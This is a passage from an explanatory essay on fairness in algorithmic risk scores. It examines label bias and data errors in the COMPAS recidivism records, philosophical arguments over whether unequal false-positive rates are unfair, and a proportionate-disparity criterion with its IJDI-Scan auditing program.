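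An auditor using the same records would not find the mistake. The scores are perfectly calibrated to recorded arrests, since 51% of A and 49% of B have a new arrest on record. The auditor would see a two-point difference in base rates and conclude that the FPR gap came from a small but real difference in risk.

The amplification is weaker, but still present, when risks vary within the groups. Suppose true risks in both groups are spread evenly between 39% and 59%, and biased records raise every score in A by two points. At a 50% threshold, the rule flags people in A once their true risk reaches 48%. Measured against what people actually do, the FPR is 50.1% in A and 40.1% in B. A two-point error therefore produces a 10-point gap between groups with identical risks. A real two-point difference produced a 9.8-point gap in the same setting.

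Errors in the predictors are easier to correct than errors in the outcome. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of two defendants, one black and one white, who have sold drugs equally often. Because police are more likely to arrest the black defendant, he has more arrests on his record, and a model that counts arrests will rate him as riskier. But accurate outcome data will show that black defendants with a given number of drug arrests reoffend less often than the model predicts, and a model that takes race into account can learn to give those arrests less weight. If the outcome data are biased too, the model has no accurate record from which to learn the correction.

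The size of the bias probably varies with the crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that, among people who commit the same drug offences, minorities are more likely than white people to be arrested. For violent crime, they cite a comparison by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp that found the racial make-up of people arrested matches both victims' reports about offenders and people's reports of their own offending. This makes violent rearrest a more trustworthy outcome, though the evidence concerns arrests in general, not Broward County in particular. In lending, the problem can be much smaller, because a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict.

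### Could biased records explain the COMPAS gap?

If black and white defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County actually reoffended at the same rate, and the recorded gap came only from missed offences, police must have been 1.3 times as likely to catch a black reoffender as a white one. That ratio is not implausible for minor crimes. For violent rearrest, the ratio would have to be about 1.5 using ProPublica's base rates or 1.75 using Corbett-Davies and Goel's, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence on violent arrests.

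But if the true rate was 51.4% in both groups, and police missed more of the white reoffenders, 296 of the 1,488 white defendants recorded as negatives would really be positives. If COMPAS flagged none of these 296 people, the white FPR would be 349 out of 1,192, or 29%. If it flagged them as often as it flagged the recorded white positives, the white FPR would be only 16%. Both figures are well below the black FPR of 44.8%.

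The error could also be in the other direction. Suppose the true reoffending rate was 39.4% in both groups, and 446 black defendants had a new arrest without having reoffended. Then 2,241 black defendants would not have reoffended. Even if COMPAS had flagged none of the 446, it would have flagged 805 of the 2,241, or 36%, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

So even if label bias accounted for the whole recorded difference in base rates, the difference in FPRs would remain, and it might be larger. The multiplier of 1.8 explains the FPR gap as an amplified difference in risk, but if there were no difference in risk, the gap would come entirely from scores that reflect the bias in the records.

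### An error in ProPublica's file

Barenstein found an error in ProPublica's data. The criminal records ended in spring 2016, so ProPublica could follow people for two years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. ProPublica correctly dropped people who were scored later and had no new arrest, but it kept 998 who were scored later and had already been rearrested. This inflated the number of rearrested people in the data by 44%.

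| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates (black, white) | 51.4%, 39.4% | 42.8%, 30.2% |
| Base-rate gap | 12.1 points | 12.6 points |
| FPRs (black, white) | 44.8%, 23.5% | 44.8%, 23.5% |
| PPVs (black, white) | 63%, 59% | 55%, 49% |
| Multiplier | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The FPRs do not change, because they depend only on negatives and the error involved only positives. The base rates fall by about nine points in both groups, so the gap between them stays nearly the same. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds, but the PPVs that supported Northpointe's defence are considerably lower.

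Barenstein notes that the violent-rearrest data have the same flaw. If the flaw inflated the number of violent positives by the same 44% in each group, the corrected base rates would be about 10% and 6.5%, and the multiplier would rise from 4.1 to about 5.5.

The error did little harm here because the COMPAS scores already existed. It could have done much more harm in a new model trained on ProPublica's file. Suppose a crude model gave each defendant the base rate of his or her racial group, with a threshold of 50%. Trained on that file, it would flag every black defendant, at 51.4%, and no white defendant, at 39.4%. Trained on the corrected file, it would flag nobody. The error raised both groups' base rates about equally, but only the rate for black defendants crossed the threshold as a result.

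Mismatched records are a smaller source of error. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% had the wrong criminal record attached, usually because of a misspelt name or wrong date of birth. Many of these mistakes would cancel out, since some add an arrest and others remove one. But if they occurred mainly in one group and all erred in the same direction, they could create or hide a two-point difference in base rates.

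### How many people it takes to tell 51% from 49%

Chance adds another source of error. The standard calculation for comparing two rates gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

Here p_A and p_B are the true rates. The value 1.96 sets the usual standard of evidence, under which two equal groups would appear different only 5% of the time. The value 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 51% and 49%, n is 7.84 × 0.4998 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 people in each group. A two-point difference is easier to detect when the outcome is rare, because the recorded rates then vary less by chance. Distinguishing 3% from 1% requires about 770 people per group.

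Broward County's data, which cover 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, are too small to reliably detect a two-point difference in base rates. For base rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 2.6 points, so a true difference of two points would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about a third of the time. The recorded difference of 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 9.6 to 14.6, is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The same is true of the gap in false-positive rates, which has an interval from about 18 to 25 points.

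The multiplier is less certain than either gap when the base-rate gap is small. For violent rearrest, the 95% interval for the base-rate gap runs from 3.2 to 6.5 points. Even if the FPR gap were exactly 19.7 points, the multiplier could be anywhere from 3.0 to 6.2. If the recorded base-rate gap were two points in data of this size, its interval would include zero, and the data would put no upper limit on the multiplier.

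A large institution can have many records overall and still have imprecise base-rate estimates for its smaller groups. In a group of 500 students with a base rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, no matter how many students are in the other groups. More records from that group would reduce the margin of error, but they would not reduce label bias.

Sampling error also affects decisions if a model estimates its scores from a sample. Suppose two groups both have a true risk of 49%, and a model that knows only a person's group estimates each group's rate from 1,000 people. With a threshold of 50%, there is about a 40% chance that only one estimate will reach the threshold, in which case the rule flags everyone in that group and no one in the other. With 10,000 people per group, the chance falls to about 5%. But if the true risk in both groups is exactly 50%, the chance stays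 close to one in two however large the samples are, because each estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold.

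## Whether unequal false-positive rates show unfair treatment

Suppose the records are sound and the scores accurate, so that a gap in false-positive rates (FPRs) reflects a real difference in risk. People still disagree about whether the gap shows that the institution treated one group unfairly. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that it does not. Their argument has four steps:

1. Fairness requires an institution to hold equally risky people to the same standard, whatever their group.
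2. An institution that applies one threshold to accurate risks does this.
3. Under one threshold, groups with different risk distributions generally have different FPRs.
4. A fair institution would therefore produce unequal FPRs too, so the inequality is no evidence of unfairness.

Step 3 is the arithmetic of the earlier sections, and nobody in the dispute denies it. The support for steps 1 and 2 comes from the costs of mistakes. An institution that wants the best expected result should detain a person with risk r when

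r ≥ (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀)

Here b₀₀ is the benefit of releasing a negative, b₁₁ the benefit of detaining a positive, c₁₀ the harm of detaining a negative and c₀₁ the harm of releasing a positive. The formula has no term for group membership. If the four values are the same for everyone, the threshold is too. An institution that set different thresholds to equalize FPRs would then release some people while detaining others who are less risky.

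Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that different thresholds could be justified if detention does more damage in one group than in another, if a lender does not have enough money for every qualified applicant, or if one decision changes the value of others. Long makes a similar allowance and points out that the justification comes from the harm that errors do, not from the groups' base rates.

### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

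The argument comes from research on police searches, where the outcome test compares how often searches of each group find contraband. A lower rate for one group suggests that officers searched its members on weaker evidence. Hedden credits the legal scholar Ian Ayres with first discussing the flaw in this reasoning, in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (2002).

Suppose officers search every driver who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. The drivers they search each have a 60% chance in one group and a 20% chance in the other, so 60% of searches succeed in the first group and 20% in the second. Comparing these success rates suggests discrimination against the second group, although the officers used the same threshold for everyone. Discrimination depends on how officers treat drivers at the margin, whom they only just decided to search, but the success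 rates also include drivers far above the threshold. This problem is called infra-marginality.

The outcome test, which compares how often searches succeed in each group, can miss discrimination. Suppose officers search white drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband, but search black drivers who have at least a 10% chance. If the white drivers they search all have a 40% chance, while half the black drivers they search have a 15% chance and half have a 65% chance, 40% of searches succeed in both groups, so the test doesn't detect the lower threshold for black drivers.

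Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a test that estimates each group's risk distribution and search threshold together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. The estimates indicated that officers searched black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. Comparison with the ordinary outcome test showed that infra-marginality can make that test's results misleading in practice as well as in theory.

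The success rate of searches is a positive predictive value (PPV). Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the criticism to every measure based on counts of right and wrong decisions, including the FPR. The criticism therefore applies to both sides of the COMPAS dispute, since Northpointe defended its tool by comparing PPVs.

### When almost everyone is near the threshold

Infra-marginality explains some FPR gaps much better than others. In an earlier example, adding 500 low-risk drug defendants to group A nearly halved its FPR. People far from the threshold caused the whole drop, so the drop is not evidence about the standard the institution applied.

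When groups are concentrated near the threshold, however, the FPR gap comes mostly or entirely from people close to it. In the example with risks spread evenly within ten points of the average, almost the whole gap came from people whom the two-point difference in risk moved across the threshold. In the 51/49 case, everyone is within one point of the threshold, so the 100-point gap results entirely from how the institution treats people at the margin, and nobody can dismiss it as a side effect of people elsewhere.

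The argument then depends on the single standard in steps 1 and 2. Step 1 gives little guidance here because it requires equal treatment for people with equal risks, and nobody in group A has the same risk as anybody in group B. Detaining everyone, detaining nobody, and detaining only group B would all satisfy it. Hedden describes the standard as a comparison of marginal cases, in which the least suspicious black person a system flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. In the 51/49 case, the system flags no one in group B, so there is nobody from that group to compare.

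The reason for detaining only group A must therefore come from the threshold, which reflects the institution's judgment of how harmful each kind of error is. If the threshold is 50%, detaining someone with a 51% risk is, by that judgment, only slightly better than releasing them. A defender of the system also has to argue that such a slight advantage can justify such a large difference in treatment, since the four steps do not include that claim.

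### Hedden's coins

Hedden reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal FPRs, then fairness does not require equal FPRs. His example is the two rooms of coins described earlier, where a rule that follows the labels has FPRs of 30% and 40% although the base rates are equal. Chance determines who gets which coin and who enters which room. The rule ignores the rooms, and no other rule can be expected to predict better.

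Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness from the literature, and the rule violates all of them except calibration. The average score among negatives, for example, is 31% in one room and 48% in the other.

Hedden argues that even if people won or lose money according to the predictions about their coins, the rule would not be unfair to anyone because of their room. This is a reply to the objection that a prediction about a coin can't be unfair because nothing depends on it. Hedden also imagines a calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults or reoffending. If we assign the people it scores to rooms at random, the rooms' FPRs can differ, yet the algorithm treats nobody differently because of their room.

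This shows that fairness does not require equal FPRs, but not that the 51/49 system is fair, because random assignment seldom produces such a pattern. Suppose ten people hold coins labelled 0.51 and ten hold coins labelled 0.49. If we divide them at random into two rooms of ten, everyone with a 0.51 coin will end up in the same room about once in 92,000 tries. A very large FPR gap between groups of thousands almost always means that group membership is connected with people's risks or with the records about them. Hedden accepts that race differs from a room in this way, since race has been a basis of oppression and influences the facts used in predictions.

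A variant in one of Hedden's footnotes is closer to the 51/49 case. The coins have no labels, but everyone in one room has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in the other has a coin with a 30% chance, so calibrated scores have to depend on the room. With a threshold of 20%, the rule would flag everyone in the 30% room and no one in the 10% room. Hedden does not call this version perfectly fair. He suggests that it may be a dilemma, or that fairness may not require both calibration and ignoring people's groups. If one requirement has to go, he would rather drop the requirement to ignore groups.

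### Long's graded papers

Long asks what a person in the group with the higher false-positive rate could complain about. In a hypothetical course, every final paper deserves either an A or a B. The grader makes mistakes, but in both discussion sections, 80% of the papers given a B deserve one.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
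| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an equally good student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert would have gained nothing by being in section 1, because the grader would have applied the same procedure to his paper. Long concludes that Filbert can complain that his grade was wrong, but not that the procedure was unfair to section 2.

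Long argues more generally that a higher FPR gives a group's members no reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Without such a reason, they have no complaint about the difference in FPRs, and if nobody has such a complaint, the difference alone doesn't make the procedure unfair. Long then supposes that the grader was a little harsher in section 1, giving 12 Bs of which 75% were correct. The FPR in section 1 would be 15%, still well below the 40% in section 2, but Filbert would now have reason to prefer section 2.

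The reply to Filbert depends on how the sections came to differ. Going by the table, an A grade is right 90% of the time in section 1 and only 60% in section 2. If the grader looked only at the papers, the A papers in section 2 must have resembled B papers more often, and Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section. But the grader might have known that section 2 was weaker and marked its doubtful papers down for that reason. Then Filbert would have had a better chance in section 1, and Long's first premise would be false.

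Long also argues that a flagged person's risk of being a false positive is the risk implied by their score, not their group's FPR. The 51/49 case shows why the FPR is an awkward measure of an individual's risk. Suppose half the positives and half the negatives in each group are under 40. The FPR is then 100% in group A and 0% in group B, but 49% for people both under and over 40. A harmless member of group A who is under 40 belongs to one group with an FPR of 100% and another with an FPR of 49%, although the institution made only one decision about her.

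Long also argues that if unequal FPRs were unfair in themselves, there would always be some reason of fairness to raise the threshold for the group with the higher FPR. To equalize the rates in the grading case, the grader would have to mark section 2 more leniently or section 1 more harshly, which seems to have nothing to do with fairness. If officials used COMPAS scores to hand out cash, they would have to make it harder for black defendants to qualify.

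### Objections to the single standard

Critics of step 1 say that the people who deserve equal treatment are the harmless ones, whatever their risk scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this to detention, where it describes a false positive as a detained person who would not have offended. It treats equal false-positive rates as the kind of fairness that due process is concerned with.

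Long answers by comparing two situations. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but there are only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each of them, man or woman, a 20% chance of being left out. When nobody knows who fits, the organizer can't run this lottery. Every decision then trades the chance of excluding someone who fits against the chance of taking someone who doesn't, and equalizing the rates at which men and women who fit are excluded means treating a man and a woman differently even when they are equally likely to fit.

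Equalizing the rates may also fail to help the people who complained. In the example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, lowering group B's threshold from 50% to 30% makes the rates equal by raising B's FPR from about 9% to 27%. This flags more harmless people in B without helping any in A. If due process protects harmless people from detention, it gives a reason to lower A's rate, but not to raise B's.

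Loi and co-authors state that some features justify giving people different outcomes, and that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in those features do not have the same prospects of benefit or harm. This principle helps locate the disagreement in what justifies detention. If actual future behaviour justifies it, all harmless defendants are equals and should have the same chance of release, which means equal FPRs. If the risk that the court can assess today justifies it, people with equal risks are the equals, and a single threshold treats them alike. A court can follow the second reading because it does not require knowing future behaviour at the time of the decision. But this reading does not explain away the thought that a harmless person has a stronger claim to freedom than a dangerous one.

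Other objections concern calibration, which the single standard needs in practice. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Hellman thinks we cannot tell whether the exam is unfair to men until we know whether its errors give them better or worse grades than they deserve.

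Long's answer covers the harmful kind of error. Suppose that 80% of white defendants with a COMPAS score of 8 are rearrested, but only 60% of black defendants with that score are. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 exposes black defendants to a 40% chance of needless detention and white defendants to a 20% chance. The effect is the same as openly using a lower threshold for black defendants. This failure of calibration harms black defendants, although Hellman's exam shows that some other failures may be harmless or even favourable.

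Hellman also disagrees with a common defence of using one threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that victims of violent crime usually know the offender, so detaining dangerous people mostly benefits the defendants' own communities. If the harms and benefits of detention are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best overall is also best for each community. The legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes judging a tool by whether it does a minority group more good than harm. Hellman thinks this is the wrong comparison, and asks whether the black people whom the tool scores are treated fairly compared with the white people it scores. On this view, a harmless person who is detained can still complain of unfair treatment, even if detention makes their neighbours safer.

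### Objections about whose risk it is

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply to Hedden by challenging the idea that a risk score is a property of the person who receives it. A coin's chance of heads is a property of that coin, and one can measure it by tossing the coin a thousand times. One cannot repeatedly release a defendant to measure their risk, so a model estimates it from what similar people did, much as one might estimate a coin's chance of heads by tossing a thousand similar coins once each.

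Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. An insurer might set a driver's premium from her own driving record or from the accidents of other people her age. The second method charges her for other people's behaviour. Viganò and colleagues regard this as wrong unless something outweighs it, as when a doctor in an emergency uses statistics about similar patients to save a life. When predictions rely on such statistics, they suggest, fairness may also require that mistakes harm different groups in proportion, and equal error rates might make the harm proportionate. They argue that Hedden's coin example doesn't rule out any of the statistical criteria, but they do not claim to have shown which one is right.

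Hedden's own paper contains a partial answer. His version with defaults and reoffending can use a model trained on other people's behaviour, and randomly assigned rooms can still have unequal FPRs without any unfairness based on the room. Viganò and colleagues could reply that real groups aren't randomly assigned rooms. Their objection also applies equally to both groups. In the 51/49 case, the system judges members of both groups by other people's behaviour, and equalizing the FPRs would not make it judge anyone as an individual. To support equal FPRs, the objection needs a further reason why harm from such predictions has to be shared equally between groups.

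A revised version of error-rate balance raises a related problem for step 2. Error-rate balance usually counts everyone who does not reoffend as harmless. The revision instead counts everyone whose chance of reoffending is below the threshold, given all the facts about them, including facts the court cannot see. It requires these people to be equally likely to be wrongly flagged in each group. Hedden's coins satisfy this requirement because the labels give each person's chance based on all the facts and the rule flags only people above 0.5, so neither room contains any mistakes by this definition.

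The verdict on the 51/49 case then depends on what the scores leave out:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| If the score is everyone's full chance | 1,000 people at 51% | 1,000 people at 49% |
| Mistakes under the revised version | None | None |
| If the score averages over hidden differences | 500 people at 2%, 500 at 100% | 500 people at 2%, 500 at 96% |
| People at 2% whom the system flags | 500 | 0 |

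In the second situation, the system treats people with the same 2% chance in opposite ways, which step 1 was meant to prevent. Yet the scores and the expected numbers of reoffenders are the same in both situations. On the revised version, therefore, a single threshold can fail equally risky people even when the scores are calibrated. These failures might mainly affect disadvantaged groups, because poverty and lack of work may count as signs of risk, and members of these groups are more likely to show such signs even when they are not dangerous.

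But a court may be unable to tell which situation it is in. A defender of step 2 can say that fairness should guide decisions, so it can't depend on facts that no reasonable investigation would reveal. A defender of the revised version can answer that ignorance may excuse a court without making the result fair, and that the court has reason to look for better information because there may be hidden differences. On either view, the ordinary FPR gap is a poor test, because it is 100 points in both situations.

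### The gap as a reason to investigate

Hellman accepts that unequal error rates do not by themselves make a system unfair, but argues that they are a reason to suspect unfairness. Her argument challenges step 4. She focuses on the ratio of the FPR to the false-negative rate. For COMPAS, if scores of 5 or more count as flags, this ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The tool seems to treat wrongly flagging a black defendant as a less serious mistake than wrongly flagging a white one.

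Hellman starts from the standard of proof. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal case, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake. One can express the criminal standard as a required level of confidence or as a balance of errors, such as William Blackstone's view that it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A court that required less confidence to convict black defendants would plainly be discriminating. Hellman argues that accepting a different balance of errors for them would be discriminatory too.

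She concedes that the recorded ratio may not reflect the balance a court has chosen. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, courts should free far more than ten people for each one they convict, because there would be no reason to think most had done anything wrong. The ratio depends on who is in the group. For the bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 points, a shared 50% threshold gives ratios of 1.4 for group A and 0.7 for group B, even though the institution weighs mistakes the same way for both.

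Hellman still thinks unequal ratios matter, for two reasons. They show how much people stand to lose if the data are wrong, which makes it more important to check the data. They may also indicate that the system compounds an earlier injustice, which she finds objectionable even when the predictions are accurate. For example, if black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving school early predicts rearrest, a model that uses this predictor disadvantages them again because of the first wrong.

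Hedden allows that unequal FPRs may be some evidence of unfairness, and Long agrees that they can be a symptom of it. Long adds that a high FPR can itself cause harm, for instance when many harmless people from one neighbourhood are detained, and that this harm could justify a higher threshold there. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* argues that many of the problems with statistical criteria come from treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. Step 4 is therefore too strong if it means that an FPR gap can never be evidence of unfairness.

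How strongly a gap in false-positive rates (FPRs) suggests unfair treatment depends on how large a gap accurate scores and a single threshold would produce. Black defendants' FPR under COMPAS was no higher than their recorded base rate would predict, so their FPR gave no sign of a separate standard. Women's FPR was higher than their base rate would predict, and the scores did overstate women's risk. This comparison is much less informative near the threshold. For the bell curves, the expected FPR gap is zero if the groups have equal risks, 16 points if their average risks differ by two points, and 31 points if they differ by four. An auditor who can't measure the difference in risk to within a point or two can't tell whether an FPR gap of 20 points is suspicious.

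Hellman's reason for checking the data is strongest in these cases. As in the example of heavier policing, a two-point error in the records can account for the whole disparity in the 51/49 case. The argument about earlier injustice is also stronger here, because if bad schools leave a two-point gap between groups, a threshold can lead to the detention of everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Hedden would answer that the unfairness may lie in social conditions or in how institutions use the predictions, and that changing those may be better than changing the algorithm. But Hellman is objecting to how institutions use the predictions, so this answer leaves much of her case unrefuted.

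Ordinary judgments of fairness also seem to depend on why groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both groups when models trained on each group separately were equally accurate, or when participants did not know how accurate those models were. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to prefer a system that kept the difference. The study offers only indirect evidence about false-positive rates, because it varied accuracy instead, nobody in the scenarios faced detention, and the researchers recruited mainly through university mailing lists and data-science groups.

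### What a harmless member of group A can complain of

The 51/49 system detains 490 people in group A who would not have reoffended. Each of them can complain that the institution was mistaken about them, as anyone wrongly detained can. They can also complain that the tool is too inaccurate to be used to decide whether people go free, since it makes barely fewer mistakes than detaining nobody would. Long accepts that a calibrated tool can be unfair because it is too inaccurate. Hellman doubts that people have a right to the best available tool, and says that such a claim would not be about unfairness between groups anyway. If the threshold were 48%, members of group B who would not have reoffended could make the same complaint about accuracy.

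Her complaint depends on group membership if she would have been released as a member of group B. Whether she would have been depends on how the model arrived at her score. If the model used group membership itself, she would have scored 49% in group B and been released. She then has a reason to prefer the other group, and Long's argument does not apply to her. But she could object to being detained because of her group even if nobody else in it had been wrongly detained, so her complaint does not rest on the FPR gap.

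Whether that objection succeeds depends on when an institution may use group membership as evidence. *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* argues that employers, banks and others can reasonably use personal features that predict what they need to know, and that doing so need not involve hostility or false beliefs. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women because a shared tool overstates women's risk. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court accepted separate tools as a way to make the assessments more accurate. A man with a high score could say he would have scored lower as a woman. Corbett-Davies and Goel would answer that ignoring sex means detaining some women who are less dangerous than men the court releases. Viganò and colleagues' principle supports the man, since the court is judging him partly by what other men have done.

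Suppose a model wrongly flags a woman in group A. If it used only facts unrelated to her group, such as the label on a coin randomly assigned to her, she would have received the same score in group B. She may still have been wronged, but not because she belongs to group A.

Many real predictors fall between these cases. The model may use earlier arrests, and she may have more of them because police watch her neighbourhood closely. If she had belonged to group B, she might have behaved the same way and had a shorter record. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) starts from the idea that a procedure should share the risk of misclassification fairly, which avoids many of the counterexamples to equal error rates. The paper finds that this idea alone gives the wrong answers in some common situations, including ones like this, where the protected trait helps to cause the predictor,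 and it proposes a principle that takes causes into account.

An auditor would need to know those causes to assess her complaint. If heavier policing added the two points that put her group above the threshold, she could say that she is detained because of how the police treat her group. She could not say this if the two points came from something unrelated to how anyone had treated the group, although the FPRs would be 100% and 0% in both cases.

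## How large a disparity a small difference can justify

The argument for a single threshold sets no limit on the gap in false-positive rates (FPRs) that a small difference in risk can justify. Error-rate balance allows no gap, whatever the difference in risk. Menghani and colleagues propose an intermediate criterion, "insufficiently justified disparate impact", under which the gap may be at most a fixed multiple, λ (lambda), of the difference in risk.

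| Standard | λ | Gap allowed, 51% against 49% | Gap allowed, 99% against 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate balance | 0 | None | None |
| Proportionate limit | 2, for example | 4 points | Any |
| Risk-adjusted regression | No limit | Any | Any |

### Comparing equally risky people

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) proposed risk-adjusted regression in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. Researchers often look for discrimination by comparing people who match on every recorded fact, but this can hide discrimination if some of those facts are irrelevant to the decision. In *Griggs*, comparing only workers with the same education would have hidden the effect of the diploma requirement. Leaving out relevant facts can instead make a fair decision look discriminatory.

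Jung and colleagues therefore use all the recorded facts, including race, to estimate each person's risk. They then compare decisions about people of different races with the same estimated risk, and check how much an unrecorded fact could change the result.

They applied this method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. In an ordinary regression that held the recorded facts constant, black and Hispanic people had about 1.2 times the odds of being frisked that white people had. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, black and Hispanic people had about twice the odds that white people had. The ordinary regression held constant reasons such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone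 had a weapon.

In the 51/49 case, risk alone determines who is flagged, so a method that tests for unequal treatment of equal risks detects none. Menghani and colleagues therefore conclude that the method would treat the 100-point gap as justified.

### The limit and where it comes from

For a group A whose negatives are riskier on average than group B's, the proportionate limit is

FPR_A − FPR_B ≤ λ × (n_A − n_B)

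Here n_A and n_B are the average true risks among each group's negatives. If A's negatives are not riskier on average than B's, the limit does not allow A a higher FPR than B. A matching limit applies to true-positive rates and uses the average risks among each group's positives.

Menghani and colleagues derive λ from the costs of errors. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging a person with risk r prevents a false negative with probability r and causes a false positive with probability 1 − r. The expected net benefit is

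r × C_FN − (1 − r) × C_FP = r × (C_FP + C_FN) − C_FP

If one person's risk is d higher than another's, the benefit of flagging that person is d × (C_FP + C_FN) higher. Adding this up over A's negatives gives the extra benefit of flagging them rather than the same number of average negatives.

The derivation sets this benefit against the harm of the disparity. It counts how many more false positives A has than it would have at the overall FPR, and gives each of these a cost C_D, on top of the ordinary cost of a false positive. The disparity is justified if its total cost is no greater than the extra benefit. The number of negatives in A cancels from both sides, which leaves the limit above with

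λ = (C_FP + C_FN) / C_D

Suppose that all three costs are equal and that each group in the 51/49 case has 1,000 people. The overall FPR is 49%. At that rate, A would have 240 false positives, but it has 490, so the harm from the disparity is 250 units. The average risk among A's 490 negatives is 1.02 points above the average among all negatives, so the extra benefit is 490 × 0.0102 × 2, or 10 units, which is 1/25 of the harm.

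### Putting a price on disparity

Institutions often have some idea of C_FP and C_FN, but rarely of C_D. Menghani and colleagues suggest asking a policymaker to compare two systems. For example, System 1 might wrongly flag 40 of 100 negatives in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, while System 2 has the same FPR in both groups. The policymaker would then say how high System 2's rate would have to be before they preferred System 1.

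Suppose the answer is 35%. System 2 then wrongly flags 70 people in total, ten more than System 1. System 1's average rate is 30%, so group A has ten more false positives under it than it would at the average rate. The policymaker considers ten additional false positives as bad as a disparity of ten, so C_D equals the cost of one false positive. In general, if the unequal rates are x and y and the common rate is z,

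C_D / C_FP = (4z − 2x − 2y) / |x − y|

Other answers imply other limits. The table assumes that the two kinds of error are equally costly:

| Common rate judged as bad as 40% and 20% | C_D, in false positives | λ | Gap allowed in the 51/49 case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.2% | 0.04 | 50 | 100 points |
| 32% | 0.4 | 5 | 10 points |
| 35% | 1 | 2 | 4 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 2 points |

Anyone who accepts the 100-point gap must therefore be unwilling to raise the average FPR by more than a fifth of a point to remove a 20-point gap. At the other end, a common rate of 40% leaves A's negatives no better off and B's worse off. Any higher rate would harm both groups, so a policymaker who refuses to do that for the sake of equality will not choose a common rate above 40%, and their λ is at least 1. Error-rate balance implies an infinite C_D, so System 1 would not be preferable however high the common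 rate.

λ also depends on the threshold t. If an institution sets t to reflect the costs of errors, then t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), and λ is 1/t divided by C_D, with C_D measured in false positives. If C_D is one false positive, λ is 2 at a threshold of 50% but 20 at a threshold of 5%. In the earlier example with base rates of 3% and 2% and a 5% threshold, the FPR gap of 8 points is well within the limit of nearly 20 points. A 5% threshold implies that missing a positive is 19 times as bad as a false positive, so a small difference in risk can justify a large FPR gap.

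### How the program searches for violations

A violation may affect people who share a combination of traits, such as young women facing felony charges. Menghani and colleagues wrote a program, IJDI-Scan, to find the subgroup with the strongest evidence of a violation. A subgroup can include any set of values for each trait, for example black or Hispanic defendants of either sex with more than five earlier offences. The five traits in their COMPAS data allow 11,907 subgroups, and the nine traits in a set of German credit records allow about 24 billion.

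To look for high FPRs, the program drops everyone who turned out positive. It then gives each remaining person an expected chance of a flag:

expected chance = overall FPR + λ × (person's risk − average risk among negatives)

If the overall FPR is 30% and λ is 2, a person whose risk is five points above average has an expected chance of being flagged of 40%. The program keeps these chances between 0% and 100% and corrects for the distortion this causes. It then scores a subgroup by how much better the actual flags fit the assumption that its members' odds of being flagged are higher than expected, compared with the assumption that they are as expected.

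The program can't score all 24 billion subgroups, so it improves a subgroup one trait at a time. It finds the best selection of races while holding the other traits fixed, then does the same for age, and continues until no such change raises the score. The result might be better than similar subgroups but not the best overall, so the program repeats the search from many random starting points.

Such a wide search will usually find, just by chance, some subgroup with more flags than expected. To allow for this, the program creates many artificial datasets, in which each person's flag is drawn at random with exactly the expected probability, and searches them in the same way. A subgroup in the real data counts as a violation only if its score is higher than the best score in 95% of the artificial datasets.

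### What the program found

In Experiment 1, only the sharp threshold could cause a violation, and the program's results matched the predicted cutoffs. With λ at 2, the FPR gap in that setting would be a violation whenever the half-width of the groups' risks was below about 24 points.

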